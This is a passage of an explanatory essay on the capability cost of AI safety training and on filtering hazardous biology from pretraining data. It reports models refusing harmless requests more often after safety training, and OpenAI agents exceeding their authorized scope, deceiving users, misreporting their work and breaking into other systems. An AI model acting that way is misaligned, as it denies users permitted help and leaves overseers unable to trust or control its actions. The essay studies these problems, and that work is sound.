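This guarantee holds only to first order, meaning that it ignores the curvature of the reasoning score. Suppose the score near the current parameters is $80 + x - y^2/2$. A step in the $y$ direction looks free because the score is flat there at the starting point, but a step of length 1 loses half a point. Taking many small steps and recalculating the directions each time reduces the problem. If $\ell_t$ is the length of step $t$ and $L$ is an upper limit on the curvature, the total loss is at most

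$$\frac{L}{2} \sum_t \ell_t^2$$

With $L = 1$, one step of length 1 could lose up to 0.5 points, while 100 steps of length 0.01 could lose up to 0.005 in total. This bound assumes an exact $g_r$. In practice, the program estimates $g_r$ from a batch of reasoning problems, so the bound doesn't cover skills missing from the training problems.

For a model with seven billion parameters, the average over five general tests fell only from 65.5% to 64.8%, but the coding score on LiveCodeBench fell from 39.8% to 33.7%. Without projection, the coding score would have been 32.5%, so projection recovered only a small part of the loss. False refusals, averaged over three tests, rose from about 5% to 22%, even though the team had included harmless requests in the training to prevent this. Sun and colleagues describe the safety tax as effectively eliminated, which is roughly true by their definition because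 it counts only losses in reasoning.

Conflicting updates are probably not the only source of damage. In the reverse case, where ordinary fine-tuning weakens a model's safety, *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that choosing the least conflicting examples lowered the attack success rate from 83% to 54%, which is still very high.

### Safety examples in the model's own words

If unfamiliar writing causes much of the damage, the model being trained could write the examples itself. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked a model to rewrite the reasoning from each safety example in its own words, and did the same with the final answer. They kept the original if a rewritten passage ran past 5,000 tokens or commented on the task instead of doing it. They then fine-tuned the model in the usual way.

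Before safety training, their model, s1.1-7B, averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests and gave safe responses to 38% of harmful requests. The results afterwards were:

| Source of the examples | Reasoning, original wording | Reasoning, rewritten | Safe responses, original wording | Safe responses, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
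| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

Rewriting recovered most of the loss from DirectRefusal, but the model still ended up 9–16 points below where it started. When the researchers used a larger share of rewritten examples, the model stayed closer to its original way of writing and kept more of its reasoning ability, which supports the idea that unfamiliar wording was an important cause of the loss.

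Some of the measured loss may come from a failure to give usable answers rather than from lost ability. After training on the original R1-ACT examples, the model scored 4.3% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing would score about 10% because questions generally have ten options. The model must often have failed to give a usable answer, perhaps because it reached the test's limit of 5,000 tokens.

Xie and colleagues found that as few as ten examples were enough to make the model refuse harmful requests. It had probably already learned to recognize them and needed only a prompt to refuse. Lee and colleagues' method, ThinkSafe, relies on this. In a note before each harmful request, they tell the model that the request is harmful and that it should refuse. The model writes its reasoning and refusal, a separate classifier discards unsafe responses, and the team trains the model to respond the same way without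 the note. The training set also includes the model's usual answers to harmless requests.

The mathematical argument for this method uses KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Let $p$ be the model's original distribution of answers to a request, and let $a$ be the share of those answers that pass the safety classifier. Call the distribution of the passing answers $p^+$. For any other distribution $r$ that contains only passing answers,

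$$\text{KL}(r \,\|\, p) = -\log a + \text{KL}(r \,\|\, p^+)$$

The first term is the unavoidable change. If a quarter of the original answers pass, it is log 4, about 1.39. The second term is zero only if the training examples follow $p^+$, and an outside teacher with a different style makes it larger. On harmless requests almost every answer passes, so training on the model's own answers requires almost no change. On harmful requests, the added note changes how the model writes, so the examples are not quite the closest possible to the model's original answers. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a small divergence does not guarantee good reasoning.

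In their tests, Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning average fell only from 64.9% to 64.4%. False refusals rose from 1.2% to 2.0%, compared with 61.6% after DirectRefusal. Harmful responses on HarmBench fell from 53% to 29%, the lowest rate of any method compared at that model size. A 29% failure rate would still be too high for most products, and these results don't show how much capability the model would lose if the rate were brought close to zero.

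### Averaging the old and new weights

The simplest remedy needs no further training. A developer keeps a copy of the weights from before safety training, $\theta_0$, and blends them with the weights from afterwards, $\theta_1$:

$$\theta = (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1$$

If a weight was 0.4 before training and 0.6 after, averaging with $\alpha = 0.5$ makes it 0.5. Lin and colleagues found that averaging gave a better trade-off between reward and general ability than nearly every other remedy they tried. When they averaged only the first third of the layers, both reward and general ability improved. They explain that early layers represent words in ways that both kinds of task need, and that the two versions of the model may depend on different imperfect clues, so the average can use both sets.

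The team then gave each third of the network its own value of $\alpha$. For Zephyr-7B-β, a chat model, this raised the reading comprehension score from 37.5 to 38.9 and how often a judge preferred its answers to GPT-4's from 8.1% to 9.3%. Lin and colleagues note that the method does not fully eliminate the tax.

Hu and colleagues had similar success with calibration and accuracy, but their safety results are much worse. For Gemma-3-12B, they blended the pretrained model with the finished assistant. ToxiGen tests whether a model avoids toxic statements about groups of people, and a higher score is safer:

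| Share of the finished model ($\alpha$) | MMLU-Pro accuracy | Calibration error | Instruction following | ToxiGen safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pretrained) | 42.4% | 0.02 | 19.4% | 43.2% |
| 0.5 | 44.1% | 0.27 | 47.5% | 43.3% |
| 0.9 | 41.4% | 0.43 | 76.2% | 58.2% |
| 1 (finished) | 39.8% | 0.53 | 77.1% | 86.4% |

A model that averaged the pretrained and finished weights equally was more accurate than either original and had half the finished model's calibration error, but it was no safer than the pretrained model. Even an average weighted 90% toward the finished model lost about two-thirds of the improvement on ToxiGen. Hu and colleagues warn developers to test any averaged model for safety before using it.

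Lin and colleagues might not have noticed such a loss on Zephyr, because they measured its alignment by which answers a judge preferred. However, they averaged two versions that could both already follow instructions, while Hu and colleagues included the pretrained model in their average. Averaging across the safety stage alone may preserve more safety than the table suggests, but a developer would have to test this.

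### Is some of the tax unavoidable?

Young's geometric theory also covers developers who accept some loss of skill. With the same limit $B$ on how far training can shift the model, and the same angle $\alpha$ between safety and a skill (not the blending share), the greatest safety gain $\Delta_S$ for a given change in the skill $\Delta_C$ is

$$\Delta_S = \Delta_C \cos\alpha + \sin\alpha \sqrt{B^2 - \Delta_C^2}$$

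With $B = 1$ and an angle of 120 degrees, the largest gain possible without losing any of the skill is 0.87. Gaining 0.95 requires giving up about 0.2 of the skill, and gaining the full 1 requires giving up 0.5.

In this theory, averaging the weights reduces the safety gain and the skill loss by the same proportion. Halving the last of those updates gives 0.5 of safety for 0.25 of lost skill, whereas the best possible update with that loss would gain 0.96. This explains why projection might do better than averaging. It does not explain why some of Hu and colleagues' averaged models were more accurate than both originals, because in the theory accuracy changes in a straight line from one original to the other.

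With many skills, the safety gain available with every skill unchanged is $B\sqrt{1-\tau}$, where the tax rate $\tau$ is the squared length of the part of the safety direction that lies within the space of skills. Suppose there are 50 skills at right angles to one another, each about 84 degrees from safety. Each adds only 0.01 to the tax rate, so a test of any single skill would barely detect its overlap with safety. Together they raise the tax rate to 0.5, which reduces the available safety gain to 71% of $B$.

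Young divides the tax rate into two parts:

$$\tau \approx \tau_0 + \frac{m'}{d}$$

Here $m'$ is the number of skills that overlap with safety only because the model has limited room, and $d$ is the number of dimensions. With 100 such skills, the second part falls from 0.024 at 4,096 dimensions to 0.006 at 16,384. The first part, $\tau_0$, comes from the subject matter and does not shrink as $d$ grows. For example, persuasive writing and manipulation both require a good model of what the reader believes.

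$\tau_0$, which Young calls the irreducible tax, does not imply a loss for every developer, because squaring the overlap discards its sign. Directions 60 degrees apart have the same tax rate as directions 120 degrees apart, but at 60 degrees a push toward safety improves the skill. A loss is unavoidable only if safety and the skill oppose each other and the developer needs more safety than the free amount. The theory also covers only fairly small changes to a model and assumes that researchers have identified the right safety direction.

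Young proposes tests of the theory but reports no experiments. Lee and colleagues' results fit part of the theory, since the loss from DirectRefusal shrank as the Qwen3 models grew from 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters. But larger models may also need less retraining to become safe, which would produce the same pattern. Calibration shows no consistent trend with size. In Hu and colleagues' tests, calibration error in the finished Gemma models fell from 0.66 at 1 billion parameters to 0.48 at 27 billion, while Qwen's rose from 0.33 at 1.5 billion to 0.45 at 7 billion.

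Sun and colleagues provide the closest evidence at the scale of frontier models. They applied their method to DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Its MMLU score fell from 86.6% to 85.3%, while the share of its responses that were safe rose from 94.6% to 98.8%. So the loss can be small in a very large model, at least on one test, and a better method might have avoided even those 1.3 points. Young's proposed plot of each task's loss against model size would help to settle whether the loss is avoidable, provided that researchers used the best available method at every size.

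## When safety makes a model more useful

The methods in the previous section try to limit how much capability a model loses in safety training. *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that some safety techniques make a model more capable than it would be without them, so the safety tax is negative. Even a company that cared only about sales would then want to use them.

The essay's main example is RLHF, which the leading developers all adopted because it made their models better at tasks and conversation. In a survey of more than 100 grant-funded alignment researchers, about 65% disagreed that advancing capability and alignment research are mutually exclusive.

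### Following instructions as a skill

Training a pretrained model to do what users want helps users draw on abilities the model already has but does not reliably use. In OpenAI's InstructGPT experiment, contractors preferred answers from a model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. On tasks where the answer should have come only from a supplied text, InstructGPT models made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But the first round of RLHF lowered scores in reading comprehension and translation, so its effect on capability depended on the task.

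Anthropic's 2022 paper *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, quoted in *The case for a negative alignment tax*, reported that models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters lost capability when trained to be helpful and harmless, while larger models gained. The paper called this unsurprising because "behaving in an aligned fashion is just another capability," and larger models learn new skills from fewer examples and forget less.

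Later results only partly fit this pattern. The larger Qwen3 models lost less reasoning ability than the smaller ones, and the far larger DeepSeek-R1 lost very little on MMLU. But s1.1-32B, at more than three times Anthropic's size threshold, lost a great deal. It was trained only to refuse, whereas Anthropic's models were trained to give useful answers as well. Size does not guarantee safety either. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) compared 32 open-weight models with 3 to 235 billion parameters and found that reasoning ability and training mattered more than size.

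The essay also cites OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model that improved at multi-step problems and did four times as well on a difficult jailbreak test. It credits both gains to rewarding each step of the model's reasoning instead of only the final answer. But reasoning training does not always make a model safer, as the rise in s1.1-32B's harmful answers showed.

### Agents that need less checking

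An agent that exceeds its instructions or misreports its work is less useful, even if it is very good at the work itself, because someone has to check it. Suppose an agent does a job that would take a person 60 minutes, and checking the result takes 20. If the agent falsely reports success and nobody notices, the user ends up ten hours worse off. If a check reveals the false report, the user loses only the 20 minutes. With these invented figures, the average time saved per job is:

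| Share of false reports | Checking every job | Checking none |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 37 minutes | 27 minutes |
| 1% | 39 minutes | 53 minutes |

At 5%, the user should check every job and saves 37 minutes on average, while at 1% the user can stop checking and save 53 minutes. Most of the gain comes from not having to check, rather than from the few extra jobs the agent completes.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, presents alignment as making the model more useful, promising that users can "delegate tasks with greater confidence." In one test, the older GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. GPT-6 Astra also completed more work, scoring 41.4% to Sol's 18.1% on AutomationBench, a test of professional tasks. OpenAI attributes the better alignment to changes ranging from the pretraining data to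 the grading used in reinforcement learning.

Good behavior can also reduce the need for other safety mechanisms. Auto-review, a separate check on an agent's actions, lowered Sol's failure rate on OpenAI's computer-use safety test from 22.0% to 4.3%, and GPT-6 Astra's from 2.4% to 1.8%. If a check intervenes mostly to stop misbehavior, it should interrupt a better-behaved agent less often.

These results show that a developer can improve safety and capability together, but they don't show that the safety work caused any of the capability gain. OpenAI changed many things between the two models and did not publish scores for a GPT-6 Astra without alignment training. Some drawbacks also don't appear in the capability scores. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI ran that test without the safeguards that customers get. The version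 released at launch refuses to write even a proof-of-concept attack, which security researchers use to confirm that a flaw is real. OpenAI acknowledges that its safety checks can interrupt legitimate work, and that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's.

### The model OpenAI did not release

If a company decides a model is too unsafe to release, the public gets no use from it. On September 28, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had canceled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, and OpenAI confirmed this the same day. The company had built the model to handle harder tasks with less human help and planned to use it in ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex.

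GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than the previous version, according to a Journal report cited in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had improved in areas such as "model laziness" but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorized scope and telling users what work it had done. It would also go beyond the original request without checking back for directions, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

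OpenAI had recently disclosed that its agents had accessed US and Australian government websites in ways it had not intended. IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) notes that the reports did not establish that GPT-6.1 Astra was involved. They also gave no new release date for the model. The earlier GPT-6 Astra had only been delayed. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was pausing parts of its work on that model but still planned to release it. OpenAI released it the following month.

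A developer should be willing to give up more capability for safety when a model might be cancelled over safety concerns. Suppose a company can build a model that scores 100 and has a 70% chance of passing its safety review, or one that scores 97 and has a 90% chance (invented figures). If an unreleased model counts as zero, the first gives users 70 points on average and the second about 87, so the second is the better choice despite its lower score.

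But a failed review prevents a release only if the company acts on the result. A developer with lower standards might have sold GPT-6.1 Astra and left its customers to deal with the deception. Similarly, machine guards saved factory owners more money once the law made them pay for injuries.

Customers probably lost much less than a whole generation of models. They could still use GPT-6 Astra, and one day after the news, Wheatley (2026) reported on a cheaper OpenAI alternative in *OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol delivers Astra-like performance at a dramatically lower price*. OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), its safety report on the next Astra and Sol models, on November 17, seven weeks after the cancellation.

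The case is also evidence against the idea that safety improves automatically with capability. GPT-6 Astra had done extremely well on OpenAI's tests of staying within scope, yet its intended successor fell short in that area within weeks. A more persistent agent may also be more likely to ignore limits that block its task, although OpenAI has not said this was the cause.

### Safety tests that mostly measure ability

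More capable models often score higher on safety tests, which can make it seem that improving safety doesn't reduce capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) investigated whether many of these tests simply measure general ability. The paper uses the term to mean presenting ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety.

The researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, and put the tests on a common scale. They then combined them into one capability score per model:

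$$C_i = \sum_j w_j z_{ij}$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is model $i$'s standardized score on test $j$, and the weights $w_j$ are chosen to spread the models out as much as possible (the first principal component). The resulting single score captured about 71% of the variation in the test scores. Finally, the team ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and calculated the correlation between the capability ranking and each safety ranking. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and −1 means they are exactly reversed.

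| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people tend to prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful and power-seeking actions in text games | −0.50 |
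| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at about 0.68 on average, so ETHICS, TruthfulQA and MT-Bench tracked general ability at least as closely as a typical capability test did. A company could raise its scores on these three tests by training a larger model, without doing any safety work.

Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of what a model knows about ethics may correlate more closely with capability than tests of how it behaves, but they warn against relying on such distinctions without measuring the correlation. For example, one part of BBQ, a test of social bias, asks questions that the text does not answer, to see whether the model falls back on a stereotype. This part had a correlation of −0.37 with capability, while the part where the text supplies the answer had a correlation of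 0.77. They criticize Google DeepMind for citing results from the second part as evidence of safety.

A safety improvement can still be valuable when it correlates highly with capability. If larger models repeat fewer medical myths, for example, their users are better off. But in that case capability improved safety, whereas a negative safety tax requires safety work to improve capability. A low correlation with capability doesn't prove that a test measures safety well.

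The result can also depend on how researchers measure capability. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra includes these scores for five models:

| Model | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | AutomationBench | Failures on OpenAI's computer-use safety test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.7 | 31.4% | 9.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63.1 | 26.9% | 11.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 62.1 | 17.4% | 18.3% |
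| GPT-6 Astra | 61.2 | 41.4% | 2.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.9 | 18.1% | 22.0% |

If $d_i$ is the difference between a model's two ranks and $n$ is the number of models, the rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The correlation between safety and capability is 0.4 when capability is measured by the Intelligence Index and 0.9 when it is measured by AutomationBench. GPT-6 Astra ranks fourth on the Intelligence Index but first in safety, and the other four models are in the same order on both. Someone could therefore use the same table to argue either that GPT-6 Astra's safety is a separate achievement or that it comes with being good at office work. Five models are far too few to decide between these two explanations.

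### Pleasing users and preventing harm

RLHF rewards answers that people like, which are not always safe or true. A programmer may prefer to hear that a program is ready, even if it has a serious flaw. The negative correlation for sycophancy means that the more capable models in Ren and colleagues' sample were generally more likely to tell people what they wanted to hear.

Commenters on *The case for a negative alignment tax* objected that a technique that can improve both safety and capability can still carry an alignment tax when someone uses it for safety. An agent that thinks through a plan before acting will make fewer mistakes. If it also considers whether the plan is ethical, it takes slightly longer, so the ethical check still has a small positive tax. The essay's defenders replied that some techniques improve safety and capability inseparably, and gave RLHF as the best example. But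 helpfulness-only RLHF, the fairer baseline mentioned earlier, would separate the two.

Another commenter argued that a developer should count what the same money could have bought. An experiment could test both objections by giving copies of one pretrained model different post-training. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Post-training | Tasks completed | Harmful requests answered |
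|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 60% |
| Helpfulness | 80% | 75% |
| Helpfulness, then safety | 82% | 5% |
| Helpfulness, then more helpfulness at the same cost | 84% | 78% |

Helpfulness training alone raises the model's score from 45% to 80%, but it also makes the model more willing to answer harmful requests. Adding safety training raises the score to 82%, so its tax is negative compared with leaving it out. A simple before-and-after comparison would miss this distinction and attribute the whole 37-point gain to alignment. Although safety training would make the model more useful, it would still put the developer at a slight disadvantage, because a competitor that spent the same money on more helpfulness training would be two points ahead.

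The experiment also needs safety tests that a model cannot pass through ability alone. One such test gives an agent an impossible task and a forbidden shortcut. No amount of skill will produce a legitimate solution, so the test shows whether the agent will stop and report the problem. OpenAI built a test of this kind after its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Researchers would need to vary the shortcuts and keep some of them out of training, because a model might learn to avoid a familiar shortcut without learning to respect limits in general.

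## Removing dangerous knowledge from the training data

Filters and safety training both leave dangerous knowledge inside the model, where a jailbreak or further fine-tuning may bring it out. A developer can instead remove documents containing that knowledge from the training data before pretraining. The developer intends the model to lack that knowledge, so the safety tax is whatever else the model loses, such as knowledge of harmless biology or neighboring subjects like medicine, or general ability.

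Developers already clean their training data for other reasons. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes removing duplicates, personal information and explicit content, and leaves filtering for individual harms to future work. Companies that do filter for dangerous knowledge rarely publish how much text they remove or what effect the filtering has.

### The Deep Ignorance experiment

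To measure the effect, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several language models from scratch that differed only in their data (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025; appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026). Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text with more science. The researchers used extra text to replace what they had deleted, so every model had the same amount of training.

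The filter had two stages. To prepare the first, another language model extracted 6,178 technical terms from about 15,000 papers on hazardous biology. A simple program then flagged every document that contained at least two of these terms, about 8.4% of the web text. In the second stage, a small classifier decided which of the flagged documents to delete.

The "strong" filter deleted every document the keyword list flagged, without using the classifier. The "weak" filter did the same with the web text but used the classifier on the final 50 billion tokens, where it deleted about 5% of documents instead of 9.4%.

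Running both stages on all the text took 0.83% as much computing as training the model. About half of that went into generating examples to train the classifier. A filter processes each document once, however large the model is, while the computing needed for training grows with the number of parameters. For a model ten times as large trained on the same text, the same filter would add only about 0.08%.

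### What the filtered models lost

The researchers tested hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, which has multiple-choice questions on weapons-related biology that is fairly harmless in itself. Guessing at random scores 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. The researchers therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone. In a second version of the test, the model rated each answer without seeing the alternatives.

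| Filter | Hazardous biology, multiple choice | Hazardous biology, answers rated separately | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Both stages on all text | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when they rated each answer separately. They stayed around ten points above chance on multiple choice, perhaps because some questions still had shortcuts.

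Almost all of the weak filter's apparent gain of nearly two points in general ability comes from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. LAMBADA scores are easy to change. In a separate check, the unfiltered model gained almost ten points on the test after a little training on multiple-choice questions. The average score on the other three tests rose by 0.1 points with the weak filter and fell by 0.8 with the strong filter.

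Losing harmless biology knowledge would barely change these averages. Only four of MMLU's 57 subjects are about biology, genetics or virology, so if each subject counted equally, a ten-point drop in all four would lower the average by 0.7 points. The researchers are referring to abilities outside biology when they report no apparent loss.

Other experiments measured how filtering affects related subjects. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medicine from the training data and tried to preserve knowledge of biology. Their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, did slightly worse in biology but no worse in other sciences or the humanities. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, removed biology articles from Wikipedia and trained a small model on the rest. It became worse at predicting text about medicine,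 chemistry and the environment. It became slightly better at history, geography and culture because more of its training text covered them, so the safety tax was negative for these unrelated subjects.

### How much harmless biology goes too

The number of harmless documents discarded for each dangerous one caught is

$$\frac{N_h \times f}{N_d \times r}$$

where $N_h$ and $N_d$ are the numbers of harmless and dangerous documents, $f$ is the share of harmless documents that the filter deletes by mistake, and $r$ is the share of dangerous ones that it catches.

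Suppose a collection of a million documents includes 1,000 dangerous ones and 50,000 harmless ones about biology (the figures are invented). A keyword list flags 98% of the dangerous documents and 40% of the harmless biology documents. A classifier then labels as dangerous 90% of the flagged dangerous documents and 5% of the flagged harmless ones.

| Filter | Dangerous documents caught | Dangerous documents missed | Harmless biology discarded | Harmless discarded per dangerous caught |
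|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords only | 980 | 20 | 20,000 | 20.4 |
| Keywords, then classifier | 882 | 118 | 1,000 | 1.1 |

The classifier keeps 19,000 harmless documents that the keyword list would discard, but it also leaves nearly six times as many dangerous ones in the data as the list does. The ratio of harmless to dangerous documents discarded also depends on how rare dangerous documents are. If only 100 of the million documents were dangerous, the keyword list would discard about 204 harmless biology documents for each dangerous one it caught.

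In a test by O'Brien and colleagues, the keyword list caught 98% of hazardous documents, and 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous, or about 1.3 harmless documents for each hazardous one. But over a third of the test documents were hazardous, a much higher share than on the web, so the amounts deleted from the web text are a better guide. The keyword list alone deleted 8.4% of that text, while a version of the filter with a more lenient classifier deleted only 0.94%. If that classifier was right, the keyword list discarded about eight harmless documents for each hazardous one.

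EleutherAI, the research group that led the study, wrote in its post *Deep Ignorance* that it was surprised deleting so much text did so little damage. The group concluded that filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much.

Rathi and Radford discarded less useful text by hiding individual tokens instead of deleting whole documents. If a history article includes a paragraph on surgery, the model can still learn from the rest. For the same loss of medical ability, hiding tokens preserved more of the model's ability in biology than deleting documents did. It could also remove more medical ability. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with hidden tokens predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power, compared with about 1/30 for deleting documents.

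The method needs accurate labels. When the researchers deliberately mislabeled some tokens, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. They could compensate by filtering more aggressively, but that made the model worse at everything else.

Filtering can also affect false refusals, because a model may need to recognize a subject to refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions but answer ordinary ones. The model trained with medical tokens removed refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing ordinary questions notably more often. The model trained with whole documents deleted refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

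### Teaching the knowledge back

Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model on the material its developer removed. To test how well filtering resists this, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 305 million tokens of papers on hazardous biology for 10,000 steps. The filtered models improved but still scored below the unfiltered one.

The team compared filtering with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's activations when a forbidden topic comes up. A small amount of the same fine-tuning undid circuit breaking, and so did fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, which taught the filtered models nothing about hazardous biology. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own documents could therefore remove circuit breaking by accident.

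Still, 305 million tokens is only about 0.06% as much text as the models originally trained on. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that such a run would now cost about $50 in computing. O'Brien and colleagues expect the data to be harder to get than the computing. WMDP's creators spent over $200,000 on their datasets and tests, and truly dangerous material should be harder to assemble than their relatively harmless substitute.

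The protein models learn from the sequences of building blocks in proteins, much as a language model learns from text. Maiwald and colleagues trained versions with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data without viral proteins. The models became worse at predicting viral proteins, while their predictions for other proteins hardly changed. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored almost all of that ability. This took more computing for larger models, but at most about $80 worth for the largest. Filtering is therefore a much greater obstacle to someone who lacks the data than to someone who lacks computing power.

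### Giving the model dangerous text

A filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of hazardous biology papers. The filtered models did little better than guessing without the summaries, but almost as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included the relevant summary. An agent that can search the web might find such a text, although a person with the same search engine could find and read it too.

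Unlike filtering, circuit breaking stopped models from using a supplied text but could be removed by fine-tuning. Combining the two methods protected against either attack alone, but no tested model withstood fine-tuning followed by a supplied text.

Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for behavior. Other researchers found that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents, while a model needs no special knowledge to be rude or try to help with a crime.

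### Confining knowledge to removable parts

Developers can also keep the dangerous documents but control which parameters learn from them. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) introduced a method for doing this. During training, each document produces a gradient, a list of the parameter changes that would improve the model's predictions for that document. Gradient routing blocks some of these changes, depending on the document's topic.

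Shilov and colleagues developed a version called selective gradient masking. They reserve a small part of each layer for the dangerous subject and call its parameters $\theta_{\text{forget}}$. The rest are $\theta_{\text{retain}}$. Training then depends on the document's label:

- For a document labeled dangerous, the whole network makes the prediction, but only $\theta_{\text{forget}}$ changes.
- For a document labeled harmless, the program sets $\theta_{\text{forget}}$ to zero, so the rest of the network learns to work without it.
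- For an unlabeled document, the whole network trains as usual.

After training, the developer sets $\theta_{\text{forget}}$ to zero permanently.

Unlike data filtering, this method can still work when many of the dangerous documents are missed. Once the reserved parameters contain some knowledge of the subject, they help the model predict similar unlabeled documents, so most of what it learns from those documents is stored there too. The researchers tested this by trying to remove Spanish from a small English-Spanish model while leaving a fifth of the Spanish text unlabeled. The training data included 144 million unlabeled Spanish tokens, but the rest of the network learned only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from 965,000, about 0.7% as many. That percentage fell as model size increased from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

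In the Wikipedia experiment, masking removed more biology knowledge than filtering did at any level of general knowledge. But the masked model needed about 5–6% more compute to match an ordinary model's general performance, whereas filtering had slightly improved general performance. The reserved part consisted of one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units in each layer.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tested a related method on larger models. They added a small module for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. A developer can switch each module on or off, so one training run gives 16 combinations. Filtering would require a separate training run for each combination.

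With 800 million parameters, the modular model was nearly as good on general text as one trained on everything. It needed at most 10% more active parameters in the layers that contain the modules. When the researchers labeled only half the data, the model with its modules turned off predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training. A filtered model did as well as an ordinary model 85% of the way through, because it had learned from all the unlabeled dangerous documents.

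The team also trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As the models grew, both filtering and modules removed more of the target knowledge relative to an unfiltered model, while the loss on other text stayed small. These results are encouraging, but the researchers ran the two largest sizes only once each. They don't know whether post-training would weaken the separation, and they warn that the method would add complexity that leading developers may not want.

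### Scientists who need the knowledge

A company can switch off a filter around a finished model for a verified virologist, but if it filtered the training data, the model lacks the knowledge the virologist needs. The company could give approved users access to a database of the missing material, because filtered models can use text they are given. It could also train the model on the material later, which Rathi and Radford expect to be reasonably efficient, though Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that this may not work as well as including the material from the start. Removable modules avoid the problem, since the company can give approved users the complete model and everyone else a version without the modules.

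Some knowledge, such as how to grow a pathogen for a vaccine, has both good and harmful uses. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that in such cases no method may be able to separate the two cleanly.

*Position* (2026) argues that the alignment community is unintentionally building tools for censors. Simple keyword filters can remove a historical event from the data, and more sophisticated filters can remove a viewpoint. Many developers train on the same public text, so someone who alters that text could affect their models without the developers knowing.

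### Learning from what the filter leaves

A capable model might infer dangerous skills from harmless facts. Filters detect text about a subject, but as Rathi and Radford point out, the text that improves a skill may not mention the subject. A model can also learn a skill from small fragments of text. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on English pages that occasionally quoted French, and the model learned some basic French.

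So far, filtering has become more effective as models grow, but Rathi and Radford warn that this could reverse if very capable models learn from the few dangerous documents that get through. The experiments cannot rule this out, because they used models of at most 6.9 billion parameters and mostly measured predictions of text or answers to short questions, not the ability to work through a long problem. A model that has to work out the missing knowledge would at least need to reason at length, which would give a monitor more chances to notice.

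### Correcting a mistake after training

If a developer discovers after pretraining that the filter missed important documents, the remedies that take little compute are weak. One is unlearning, which means training a finished model to lose specific knowledge. In the Wikipedia experiment, a model treated with a leading unlearning method regained its biology knowledge after only 50 steps of fine-tuning. The filtered models took 325 to 350 steps, and the model with selective gradient masking took 350.

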